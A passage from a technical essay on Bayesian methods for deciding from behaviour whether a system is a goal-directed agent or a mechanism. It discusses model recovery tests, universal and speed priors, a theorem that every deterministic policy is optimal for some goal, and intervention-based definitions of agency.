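4. Count how many of the agents the method calls agents, and how many of the devices it calls devices.

The resulting table of counts is a *confusion matrix*. It gives the probability of each verdict for a known kind of system. An observer of an unknown system needs the probability of each kind of system given the verdict, which Wilson and Collins call the *inversion matrix*. They simulated five models of how people choose between two slot machines, with 1,000 choices in each dataset. A model that chose at random always came out best on its own data. But noisy data from the other models often looked random too, so when the random model came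 out best, the probability that it had produced the data was only 54 percent. The most complex model came out best on only 30 percent of its own datasets, but when it came out best on any dataset, it was the true source 97 percent of the time.

In the maze, the method could often mistake clumsy agents for devices but seldom mistake devices for agents. If so, a verdict of "agent" would deserve more trust than a verdict of "device". We can't tell from the six published trajectories whether this is the case.

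The results of such a test depend heavily on which systems the experimenter simulates. In Wilson and Collins's example, the models were much easier to tell apart when they behaved less randomly. For the maze, the obvious choice is to draw agents and devices from the observer's own priors. Bayes' rule then guarantees that 90 percent of the trajectories with a P(agent) of 0.9 come from agents. The test would help catch programming errors and show how often the method gives a P(agent) close to 0 or 1.

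But systems drawn from these priors behave erratically. A device drawn from the uniform prior takes its most probable action in a given context only about 52 percent of the time on average, and the average agent makes a mistake on half its steps. The triangle that follows walls and the one that heads straight for the magenta balloon behave far more regularly. A useful test would therefore include competent agents and strict rule-followers as well. It should also include systems that belong to neither class, such as random walkers, agents with a wrong map, and devices with a memory.

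Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, give a recent example of model recovery in practice. In one of their tasks, a participant repeatedly chooses between two buttons, one of which pays out more often than the other. They compared three models:

- a learner that updates its beliefs about the buttons by Bayes' rule
- a simpler learner that corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of the error after each outcome
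- a model that presses buttons at random

Each setting of the models was used to simulate 60 participants making 300 choices each, and the results were analyzed as if they came from real people. When the random model generated the data, the comparison favored it with a probability of 1.00. The comparison also reliably identified the Bayesian learner as long as it accidentally pressed the wrong button less than 40 percent of the time. Above that level, the comparison favored the random model. The limit was similar for the simpler learner. In a second task, in which participants judged which of two striped patches had more contrast, the limit was about 35 percent.

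Experimenters can use the recovery test to learn in advance which verdicts to trust. When Ostwald and colleagues analyzed 60 real participants in the button task, they estimated accidental error rates of at most 25 percent, well within the range where recovery had worked. The Bayesian learner was the best model for 44 participants and the simpler learner for the other 16. The gridworld experiments have no comparable range. We don't know, for example, whether the method could still identify an agent with an error rate of 40 percent after 50 steps. The limits would probably be stricter than in the button task, because each verdict in the button-task simulations used 18,000 choices from 60 simulated participants, while each gridworld verdict uses a single trajectory.

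Even a model that wins the comparison may describe the behavior poorly, so Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the winning model and comparing its behavior with the original. Ostwald and colleagues did this and found that their simulated participants chose the better button more often than real people did in the first few trials, and less often after the tenth. The same check could be informative for the 66-step route. A simulated agent with an error rate of 0.23 would scatter its mistakes along the whole route. If the real triangle made most of its mistakes in one long detour, the simulated route would look different from the real one, even though the agent class won.

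### A rule that passes for a plan

Recovery tests can also reveal flaws in a method that looks sound. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, examined a task that many psychologists use to tell planning from habit. In their simplified version, the participant chooses action A or action B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but one time in five this is reversed. One state gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swap from time to time.

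Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in state b by chance and gets a reward. Someone acting from habit should repeat A, because it just led to a reward, while a planner should switch to B, because B leads to state b more reliably. Experimenters therefore treat such switching as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues then simulated a system that does not plan. It learns a fixed mapping from the last outcome to the next choice, such as "after a reward in state b, choose B". Both the standard analysis and an improved one, which had corrected a different error, classified it as a planner.

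In Orseau and colleagues' terms, a device had been mistaken for an agent. Their method might have avoided this mistake, but only if the observer had included in the device class tables that use the last outcome as context, which would predict these choices very well. A recovery test has the same weakness, since it reveals such a device only if the experimenter thinks of simulating one.

### Later work

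The gridworld experiments appear to have no published replication or public code, although the formulas are simple enough that anyone could repeat the experiments. The closest extension is by Xu and Rivera, who point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera generated every policy themselves, so their evaluation comes close to a recovery test, but their classifier only had to tell reward-driven policies from random ones. Telling a goal from a regular habit, such as following walls, is harder.

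Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained some versions on every token (a word or part of a word) of a set of math problems and others on only one random token in each text. They regard the second kind as similar to pursuing a goal with rare rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart on a different set of math problems, and it placed a version trained on ten tokens in between. The way a model was trained therefore leaves detectable traces, but it's much less clear that those traces have anything to do with goals. The classifier also doesn't use behavior.

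*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model on 300 random grids instead of relying on a single maze. The grids come in five sizes and range from open floors to dense mazes, and the model attempts each one ten times. Every attempt ends after 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, to exclude runs in which the model gets stuck moving back and forth. This limit would have cut off the 66-step route to the blue balloon at step 54. The evaluation compares the model's moves with optimal ones, so it measures how well the model pursues a known goal but doesn't test whether a rule would predict the same moves better.

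*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also works only from a system's external behavior, but it doesn't try to separate agents from other systems. It treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. The paper contrasts this approach with empirical attempts to distinguish agents from non-agents, which must start with well-defined classes of both. Orseau and colleagues could define these classes in the gridworld by listing four balloons and 24 contexts. Outside the gridworld, an observer would need another way to decide which goals and rules to consider.

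## Priors over all computable devices and goals

In the gridworld, adding the goal "keep circling this block" to the four balloon goals changed the odds from 65 to 1 against agency to 730 to 1 in favor. An observer could avoid disputes about which hypotheses to include by including every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Orseau and colleagues describe this version of their method but didn't run it. To weight infinitely many programs, they use the *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s and which gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^−l.

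### What the universal prior guarantees

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) explains the prior in terms of coin tosses. A coin toss determines each bit of the input to a universal machine, which can run any program. The chance of tossing a particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024, and for a 20-bit program it is about one in a million. Short programs therefore get most of the weight, but every program gets some.

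The general bound for mixtures covers every computable device. If the program for device d has l(d) bits, the mixture's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of d by at most l(d) × ln 2. This holds for trajectories of any length, and the observer doesn't need to know d.

This guarantee can require many moves to become useful. If the shortest program for a device has 200 bits, the excess is at most 138.6, which is also the negative log-likelihood of 100 random moves in the gridworld. The table of 24 contexts had a negative log-likelihood of only 52.5 over ten laps of wall-following, including the moves it needed to learn the rule. But over 10,000 moves, an excess of 138.6 is less than 0.014 per move. The guarantee also covers every computable rule, including those that no table of contexts can express.

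Goals can have the same kind of prior. A utility function u gets a weight of 2^−l(u), where l(u) is the length of a program that computes it. Orseau and colleagues describe the most general version as "inverting" AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans optimally under a universal prior over environments. Neither AIXI nor Solomonoff's mixture is computable, so an observer can only approximate them.

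### A device that contains a planner

If every program counts as a device, programs that plan are devices too. One such program contains a map of the maze and a planning procedure, and it reads the rest of its input as a description of a goal. It computes the optimal actions for that goal, averages over the error rates, and returns exactly the same probabilities as the agent hypothesis.

Let c be the length of the map and the planning procedure in bits. It is the same for every goal. The device that plans for goal u then has c + l(u) bits, so its weight is 2^−c times the weight of u in the agent class. Adding up these devices for all goals gives

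M(devices) ≥ 2^−c × M(agents)

and therefore

odds for agency = M(agents) / M(devices) ≤ 2^c

This bound doesn't depend on the length of the trajectory. With equal priors for the two classes, the odds for agency cannot exceed 2^c, even if the triangle heads straight for one balloon after another for years.

A small example shows how the odds level off. Suppose the agent class contains a single goal and allows no errors, and exactly one of the four moves is optimal at each step. The device class assigns a weight of 2^−20 to a planner for that goal and the rest to a device that chooses moves at random. The triangle makes only optimal moves.

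| Optimal moves | Odds for agency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,023 |
| 10 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 1,000 | 1,048,576 |

At first, each move multiplies the odds by about four, because the device class predicts moves little better than chance. After ten moves, the planner has half the weight within the device class, and after 20 it has nearly all. From then on, both classes make the same predictions, so further moves can't change the odds.

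Orseau and colleagues call the planner an "interpreter" and note that it limits how long the description of an agent as a device needs to be, but they don't work out how this affects the odds. The argument requires the agents' policies to be computable, which they are in a maze. In more general environments they may not be, because a program can approximate the values of two actions to any precision without ever determining whether they are exactly tied.

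### A goal that contains a rule

The reverse construction turns a device into a goal. Given a deterministic device d, such as "turn left at every wall", we can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one d prescribes and 0 otherwise. The action d prescribes is then the only optimal one at every step. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar construction in its proofs, with environments that reward one policy and punish any departure from it.

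Suppose it takes c′ bits to encode "reward whatever the following device prescribes". Adding a device d of length l(d) then gives a goal of c′ + l(d) bits. If all T steps follow d, this goal has likelihood 1/(T + 1) under the flat prior over error rates, so the agent mixture is at least 2^−(c′ + l(d)) / (T + 1). The device mixture can't exceed 1, so the odds for agency are also at least this large.

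The factor T + 1 comes only from uncertainty about the error rate. An observer who reserves half of the prior for an error rate of exactly zero can replace this factor with 2, so the odds against agency never exceed 2^(c′ + l(d) + 1). If the device class contains only deterministic devices, we can sum over all of them as before, and l(d) drops out of the bound. With c′ = 20, the odds against agency would then never exceed about 2.1 million to 1. In the gridworld, the odds for the wall-following triangle passed 31 million to 1, because none of the four goals there could produce the same behavior as a rule.

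This construction doesn't work for every random device. A device may go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, but an agent, as Orseau and colleagues define it, chooses with equal probability among its optimal actions and with equal probability among its mistakes.

For a planner with a computable policy, or a system that follows a fixed rule, the observer's initial bias has less and less effect on predictions, because the total excess loss has a fixed limit. The odds between the agent and device classes have a fixed limit for the same reason, so the bias continues to affect classification. Once the observations have singled out a description of the behavior in each class, the odds reflect the lengths of those two descriptions, and more observations won't change that.

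### How long is the planner?

The length of a description depends on the programming language. If an observer's universal machine has a built-in planning instruction that includes the map and takes only three bits, the odds for agency can never exceed 8 to 1, so P(agent) stays below 0.89. On a machine where the same planner takes 50 bits, the limit is about 10^15 to 1.

Theorists of program length usually treat such differences as harmless, because the length of the shortest program for a given output differs by at most a constant between two universal machines. They hope this constant is small, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) assumes that for any two natural systems, a short program on one can interpret all programs for the other. Andrei Kolmogorov, who developed the theory in the 1960s, expected reasonable choices of machine to change the length by hundreds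 of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small enough for his example, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*.

Kolmogorov complexity isn't precise enough for calculating odds, because it is defined only up to a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Leonid Levin's warning that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a constant of tens of bits is acceptable. The bound on the odds of agency has complexity in the exponent, so if the planner is 100 bits longer on one machine than on another, the highest possible odds are about 10^30 times greater on the first.

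Existing programs give a rough idea of the sizes involved. A page from the IOCCC, a contest for obfuscated C programs, shows a 232-bit interpreter for binary lambda calculus, a minimal language, written in that language. According to Bauwens and colleagues, John Tromp compressed a universal program in a related system to 425 bits. They recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could once fit into a few kilobytes, which suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits. None of these programs plans, and a planner for the gridworld would need a search procedure, the rules for movement and the map. Listing which cells of a 20-by-20 maze are walls takes 400 bits by itself. So c is probably at least several hundred bits in any language that wasn't designed for planning.

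With a planner of that length, the bound hardly matters for short trajectories. The strongest result for an agent in the gridworld was a difference of 34.18 in negative log-likelihood, or about 49 bits, on the run where the goal changed. Even a bound of 232 bits would allow odds of about 10^70 to 1, so in practice the bound rarely prevents a confident answer. On a long trajectory, however, the final odds may mostly reflect how hard it is to write a planner on the observer's machine.

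Leike and Hutter found an even stronger dependence on the machine for AIXI. Using a different machine changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant, but it can completely change what AIXI does. It can also change how policies rank on an intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal prior under which that policy scores almost as high as possible.

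An obvious response is to allow only natural machines. In 2009, Hutter called identifying them the most important open problem of universal induction, and probably the hardest. One proposal is to allow only machines that have short translations to and from some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the weights never settle into a stable distribution.

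### Charging devices for computing time

Orseau and colleagues respond to the interpreter problem with a *speed prior*, which also penalizes a device for the time it takes to run. Planning takes time, so a device that secretly plans loses weight compared with one that reacts directly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version in which a program's weight is

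2^−l / t

where t is the number of computing steps it needs to produce the whole sequence. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. The prior thus allows a trade between storage and computation. A device can look up a stored route quickly, at the cost of a longer program, or it can use a short program that works out the route.

The maximum odds for agency are now roughly 2^c × t instead of a fixed 2^c, but they rise slowly because the penalty depends only on the logarithm of time. For a planner that performs a billion operations per move, the penalty is 36.5 bits after 100 moves and 43.2 bits after 10,000. Filan and colleagues prove a more general result. For any data source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, their prior gives each sequence at least its true probability divided by a polynomial in the sequence's length, so the mixture's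 excess loss grows at most logarithmically with that length instead of staying below a constant.

The effect is much larger when planning is slow. A planner that checks every sequence of n moves in the gridworld has 4^n sequences to consider, which adds a penalty of 2n bits, or 100 bits for looking 50 moves ahead. Orseau and colleagues write that the speed prior greatly weakens the invariance theorem, the result behind the fixed bound. This is true for exhaustive planning, but in a small maze a program can find shortest routes quickly, so the penalty for a hidden planner would be modest.

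The speed prior also has the advantage of being computable, but Filan and colleagues' method for approximating their version takes time doubly exponential in the length of the sequence. They show by contradiction that no polynomial-time method exists. If one did, a program could use it to always output whichever symbol is less likely under the prior. This sequence would be quick to compute, so predictions from the prior should have few errors, yet by construction every prediction would be wrong.

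### Doubling the penalty on goals

Penalizing only the devices for computation time creates the opposite problem. The weight of a goal depends only on the length of its description, so the agent class incurs no penalty for the time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues worry that everything may then look like an agent.

Suppose the best device for some system has 100 bits and needs 1,000 operations per move. After 10,000 moves, it has used ten million operations, so its weight is 2^−100 divided by ten million. The goal "do what this device would do" might take 110 bits, and the prior doesn't penalize the operations needed to compute it. If the observer again reserves half of the prior for error-free agents, the odds favor agency by about 4,900 to 1, even though the system follows a fixed rule.

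To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of a goal from 2^−l(u) to 2^−2l(u). In the example, this reduces the disguised rule's weight by another factor of 2^110, and the odds become about 3 × 10^29 to 1 against agency.

Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of two as one possible setting and don't derive it, and a factor of 1.5 would also have reversed the result in the example. The factor also penalizes real goals as much as disguised rules. If a system plans for a goal of 400 bits, using a planner of 300 bits with a running-time penalty of 37 bits, the agent hypothesis has a weight of 2^−800 once the goal's length is doubled. A device containing the same planner and goal has a weight of 2^−737, the total of all three terms. The observer would therefore prefer the device by 63 bits, or about 10^19 to 1, although both hypotheses describe the same planning for the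 same goal.

In general, the comparison favors a goal's own planner, relabeled as a device, over the goal once l(u) exceeds c plus the time penalty. In this example, the threshold is 337 bits, or about 42 bytes. A program that scores a finished game of go would probably be longer than that, so the explanation "it wants to win at go" could lose to a device that runs the planner for that same goal.

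Whether the doubled penalty works also depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Orseau and colleagues cite both Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version from 2002 and the paper by Filan and colleagues. Filan and colleagues show that the original is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weighting programs by 2^−2l / t, so the penalty for a device's length is already doubled. Doubling the penalty for a goal's length then only makes the two penalties equal again, and the problem with disguised rules returns. In the example with 100 and 110 bits, the odds would be about 5 to 1 for agency after 10,000 moves and would keep rising.

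An observer could penalize agents for planning time in the same way as devices. The penalties for an agent and the device that imitates it would then cancel, and the odds would again have a limit of roughly 2^c. Any prior that lets the odds for agency keep growing has to penalize planning less when it is part of an agent.

### Goals made to fit

The class of all computable goals includes some that fit the behavior for uninteresting reasons, such as one that rewards exactly the path the observer has just seen. The weight of this goal depends on how many bits it takes to describe the path. In the gridworld, there are four possible moves at each step, so a patternless path of T moves takes 2T bits. The goal's weight is therefore at most 2^−2T, even before counting the bits needed to encode the instruction "reward this path". Random choice produces the path with probability 2^−2T, so the goal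 does no better than random choice even without the doubled penalty. With the penalty, its weight is at most 2^−4T, far below chance.

A path with a repeating pattern, by contrast, takes few bits to describe. "Right, down, left, up, repeated" is short whether the triangle goes around the block ten times or a thousand, and so is the goal of following that path. But the rule that produces the path is equally short, so the agent and device explanations differ only by the few bits that turn the rule into a goal, and the result depends on the constants discussed above.

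Like the utility function that is zero everywhere, a constant reward predicts behavior no better than chance, even though its description is very short and every policy is optimal for it. If all four actions are optimal, the agent formula gives each a probability of (1 − ε)/4, which is at most 1/4.

Nearly constant rewards do only slightly better. Suppose a utility function gives 1 everywhere except in one cell. The triangle can always avoid that cell later, so all four moves are equally good unless the triangle is next to the cell. In that case, three moves are optimal, and each has a probability of at most 1/3. If the triangle passes the cell ten times without entering it, the likelihood is at most (4/3)^10, or about 18, times the likelihood under chance. This seems a reasonable amount of support for the hypothesis that the triangle avoids the cell.

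Constant reward can still favor the agent explanation when the behavior is random. For the gridworld's run of 100 random moves, suppose the observer adds constant reward as a fifth goal with equal weight, and treats an agent with no wrong actions as making no errors. The agents' score improves from 144.11 to about 140.2, and the odds shift from 12 to 1 in favor of a device to about 4 to 1 in favor of an agent. The triangle would count as an agent that doesn't care what happens. Adding random choice to the device class removes this advantage, and a universal device class already includes random choice.

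### Agents with predictable mistakes

With a universal device class, the agent explanation can also lose to a device explanation because of how the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the triangle wants the blue balloon and one action is optimal at each step. The triangle takes this action 90 percent of the time. On the other 10 percent of steps, chosen at random, it always veers to the left of the best direction.

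The agent hypothesis can fit the error rate of 0.1, but it spreads the mistakes evenly over the three other moves. A device can contain the same planner and also specify that mistakes go to the left.

| Move | Agent hypothesis | Device with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| best direction | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| left of it | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| each of the other two | 0.033 | 0 |

The two hypotheses predict the good moves equally well, but each mistake is three times as likely under the device hypothesis. The agent hypothesis therefore loses an average of 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11 nats, of log-likelihood per step relative to the device hypothesis. If the planner takes 300 bits to describe and the habit of veering left takes another 20, the device hypothesis has a prior penalty of 320 bits, or about 222 nats. The evidence offsets this penalty after about 2,000 steps. Each further 1,000 steps multiplies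 the odds against agency by more than 10^47.

The same thing happens if the direction of the mistakes is random but their timing isn't. Suppose the triangle goes wrong 40 percent of the time at difficult junctions, which make up a quarter of the steps, and never elsewhere. The overall error rate is still 0.1, but a device that distinguishes the junctions gains about 0.16 per step. For the same reason, the comparison would eventually favor the device explanation for a chess player with characteristic blunders.

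If the triangle's mistakes occur at a constant rate and are spread evenly over the three wrong moves, the agent hypothesis describes them correctly, and no device can keep gaining on it in the long run. The agent hypothesis loses ground only when the mistakes have some regularity that its error model leaves out. A better error model would remove the loss in these two cases, but the observer would have to think of each kind of regularity in advance, whereas the universal device class already contains them all.

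The winning device in the first case consists of a planner, a description of the blue balloon and a tendency to veer left. An observer who looks only at the posterior would conclude that the triangle is a device, even though, under the best explanation of its behavior, it is still trying to reach the blue balloon.

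## Whether behavior alone can separate agents from other systems

So far, the observer has seen a single trajectory and has had to guess how the system would behave otherwise. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) argue in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that even an observer who knew how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs might not be able to tell agents from other systems. McGregor also co-wrote the 2018 paper that introduced the method.

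### Every deterministic system has a goal that fits

McGregor and colleagues describe a system by its *transducer*, which gives a probability for each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, the transducer becomes a new transducer that describes the remaining steps. A transducer contains the same information as a device in the general definition and leaves out what happens inside the system.

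A *teleo-environment* represents the goal and beliefs that an observer attributes to the system. It takes the system's actions and returns inputs, along with a signal of "success" or "nothing" that the system never receives. The system's supposed goal is to make success occur at least once, and further successes make no difference. The inputs come from the world the system supposedly believes in, which may be very different from the real one. A policy is *optimal* for a teleo-environment if no other policy makes success more probable, and *uniquely optimal* if every other policy makes it less probable.

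The main theorem of *Formalising the intentional stance 2* is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. The proof constructs a "testing environment" for any deterministic policy. In the testing environment for the triangle that goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns left, each step shows a random kind of cell and brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the triangle follows its rule. After the first move that breaks the rule, success never occurs.

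A triangle that always follows the rule gets another 3/4 chance of success at every step, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Suppose a rival behaves the same way, except that if the first cell it sees after moving up is a wall, it turns right instead of left. The rival fails if that cell is a wall (probability 1/6) and neither of the first two steps brings success (probability 1/16). Its chance of failure is 1/96, so wall-following is better. Any other departure from the rule, however late or unlikely, also leaves some chance of failure.

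For the other half of the theorem, suppose a triangle turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 at the first wall. Its chance of success is a weighted average of its chances if it always turns left at that wall and if it always turns right. The better of these two policies does at least as well as the average, so the random policy can't be uniquely optimal. It can still be optimal, for example when success is impossible and all policies are equally good.

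Unique optimality is therefore a poor test of agency. The wall-follower passes it, while a triangle that heads for the blue balloon but makes random mistakes fails.

Requiring the attributed beliefs to change consistently over time does not prevent any deterministic policy from being interpreted as an agent's. Every such policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, and McGregor and colleagues show that after each step, the rest of an optimal policy remains optimal for an updated version of its teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes success has not yet occurred. For example, suppose the first step either brings success and leads to room X, with probability 0.9, or brings nothing and leads to room Y. The system can't tell the rooms apart, and success on the next step requires action A in room X and action B in room Y. The best policy is to take B, because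 in room X the system has already achieved its goal. The system therefore acts as if it were certain to be in room Y, although room X is nine times as likely.

### Two explanations of one system

The argument against recognizing agents by their behavior has four steps:

1. A transducer contains everything an observer could learn from a system's behavior.
2. To recognize agents by their behavior, an observer needs a feature that the transducers of agents have and those of other systems lack.
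3. The natural candidate is that the behavior is the best way to pursue some goal, given some belief about the world.
4. Every deterministic transducer has this feature.

So this feature can't separate a deterministic planner from a wall-follower. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite the 2018 method as an approach that would have to overcome it. They also object to treating the agent and device explanations as competing hypotheses because, in their view, a mechanism and a goal are two kinds of explanation for the same system's behavior.

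Orseau and colleagues agree that the agent and device descriptions both apply to every physical system, yet the posteriors they assign to the two add up to 1, as if only one could be right. This is reasonable only if the posterior reflects which description predicts better.

A defender of the Bayesian comparison would reject the third step. The comparison depends on how probable the behavior is under goals whose weights the observer has fixed in advance, not on whether some goal fits the behavior. The testing environment for wall-following is only one of an enormous number.

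Whether it helps to attribute a goal to a system also depends on what the observer already knows. An observer who knows the whole transducer can predict the system perfectly without one. But if the observer has seen only ten moves, assuming that the system wants the blue balloon may help predict the eleventh. Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance was that it improves predictions, so his reason applies only in the second case.

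But this reply makes the result depend heavily on the list of goals. Suppose the observer replaces the four balloons with one testing environment for each of the gridworld's 281 trillion device tables, all equally weighted, and the wall-follower again makes ten laps of the empty room. One table in 65,536 agrees with the wall-follower in all eight contexts it visits, which adds 11.1 to the agents' negative log-likelihood. The unknown error rate adds ln 121, or 4.8, for a total of 15.9. The device mixture's negative log-likelihood was 52.5, so the odds favor an agent by more than 10^15 to 1.

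The agents score so much higher because they have only one error rate to estimate. If the devices use the same noise model, the two mixtures score the same on these laps, and the posterior stays at one half. Neither result distinguishes wall-following from pursuing a goal, so the result of the original experiment depended mostly on the four-balloon list.

The gridworld's observer also fixes the agent's beliefs by calculating optimal actions from the real map. This rules out test environments that show random cells, but a goal can impose the same test in the real maze by allowing success only while the triangle follows its rule. The optimal policy is then not unique, because the real maze never shows the triangle a wall where there is none, and policies that differ only in their response to such a wall are equally good. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that a teleo-environment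 can single out one policy only if every input remains possible at every step that policy can reach.

McGregor and colleagues offer no alternative way to weight the goals, and they acknowledge that their framework identifies the interpretations consistent with a behavior but can't yet rank them as better or more natural. They also doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying the agent believes any other behavior would be fatal. The theorem therefore rules out defining an agent as any system whose behavior fits some goal. It doesn't rule out comparing weighted goals, but it shows that the weights need a justification that the behavior can't provide.

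They suspect that the answer lies in *bounded rationality*, which means doing as well as possible with limited resources. The theorem can fail when resources are limited. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver wants to take the second of many identical motorway exits but can't remember how many have passed. If the driver exits with probability p each time, the chance of taking the second exit is p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal strategy for a driver without memory, although a driver who could count would always succeed. An observer who knew a system's limits might be able to exclude many goals, but nobody has yet used this idea to produce a ranking.

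### Moving the balloon

The observer in the 2018 paper only watches, but an experimenter could also change something and see how the system reacts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on such changes, counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A company would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

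They make two criticisms of the 2018 method. When a system has only a few possible behaviors, such as one choice between left and right, there is too little behavior to favor either explanation. The method also uses only what the system actually does, so it might wrongly classify the rock as an agent. The second criticism is a little unfair, because "it stays where it is" predicts the rock's behavior as well as "it wants to block the pipe" does. The likelihoods would be equal, as they were for Dennett's lectern, so the result would depend on the prior. Still, watching the rock for longer wouldn't help.

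The corridor example shows how much evidence an intervention can add. After the triangle has moved right ten times toward the balloon, the odds for agency are 6.5 to 1. The experimenter then moves the balloon behind the triangle, and the triangle knows this. The table uses the gridworld's original formulas to show how one more move changes the odds.

| Balloon | Next move | Probability under the agents | Probability under the devices | Odds for agency | P(agent) |
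|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| still ahead | right | 0.92 | 0.79 | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| moved behind | left | 0.92 | 0.07 | 83 | 0.99 |
| moved behind | right | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

If the balloon is not moved, another move to the right is only weak evidence, because both explanations predict it. Moving the balloon makes the predictions diverge, so a single move then multiplies the odds by about 13 or divides them by about 28.

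However, a triangle with the fixed rule "step toward the balloon" would also turn back. Kenton and colleagues would not count this as adaptation, because the same rule has only received a different input. They look for a change in the rule itself, which they illustrate with a mouse on a row of three squares.

The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and it sometimes slips to the other side. The cheese is usually on the right. The experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese and then runs many trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change. A mouse that wants cheese should choose as follows:

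| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | right |

The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about its own final position. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, a mouse that only wants cheese has no reason to adapt to the ice. If the mouse stops adapting, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

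An observer can apply Bayes' rule to these responses too. There are 16 ways to assign left or right to the four conditions. If the device class gives each pattern the same weight, the pattern in the table has a likelihood of 1/16. If the agent class contains only the goals of getting the cheese and avoiding it, the likelihood is 1/2, and the odds for agency are 8 to 1. If the agent class instead contains a goal for each of the 16 patterns, the odds are even. The four responses are better evidence than a single choice would be, but how strongly they support agency still depends on which goals the observer considered beforehand.

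### The thermostat and its designers

In the simplified thermostat example, the rule "on if colder, off if warmer" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" predicted the same outputs, so observation could never separate them. Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the heater with a cooler. The goal now requires the opposite outputs, but an existing thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. If both explanations have an error rate of 0.1, each such output multiplies the odds in favor of the rule by nine.

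The thermostat could still have the goal but falsely believe that the heater is unchanged, in which case the goal predicts the same outputs as the rule. An experimenter can tell a person about the change, but a thermostat's only input is the temperature. The test therefore works only if the experimenter can give the system the relevant information, and whether the system could understand it is part of what the test is supposed to establish.

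The result also changes if the system includes the designers. If they had known that the device would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. On this definition, the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. Similarly, reinforcement learning in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't. AlphaGo's policy network would therefore probably not be an agent on its own, although it was Orseau and colleagues' clearest informal example of a system best described by a goal.

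Kenton and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that their procedure finds all the agents in a causal model and nothing else. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Another is that only agents' decisions adapt to their consequences in the way the procedure detects. That assumption excludes the difficult case, in which a mechanism adapts in the same way without being an agent.

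The determinism theorem also covers most interventions. The experimenter's changes to the maze affect the triangle only through its inputs, and a transducer specifies the response to every sequence of inputs. Someone who knows the transducer could therefore predict the result of moving the balloon without doing the experiment. A planner that turns back and a huge table that lists the same responses have the same transducer.

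Redesigning the thermostat is different because it produces a new thermostat with a new transducer. But the observer can treat the thermostat and its designers as one larger system, with information about the heater among its inputs. If that system is deterministic, it too is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. Intervention therefore helps an observer with limited evidence, but the observer still needs a prior over goals and beliefs.

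### Relative to an observer, a frame or a model

Orseau and colleagues treat agency as relative only to the observer's knowledge and computing power. They assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so two observers with the same hypothesis classes and priors must assign the same probability to agency after seeing the same trajectory.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on choices made before judging it. The paper uses a common account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Deciding whether a system has any one of these properties requires a prior choice, and the paper calls the four choices together a *reference frame*.

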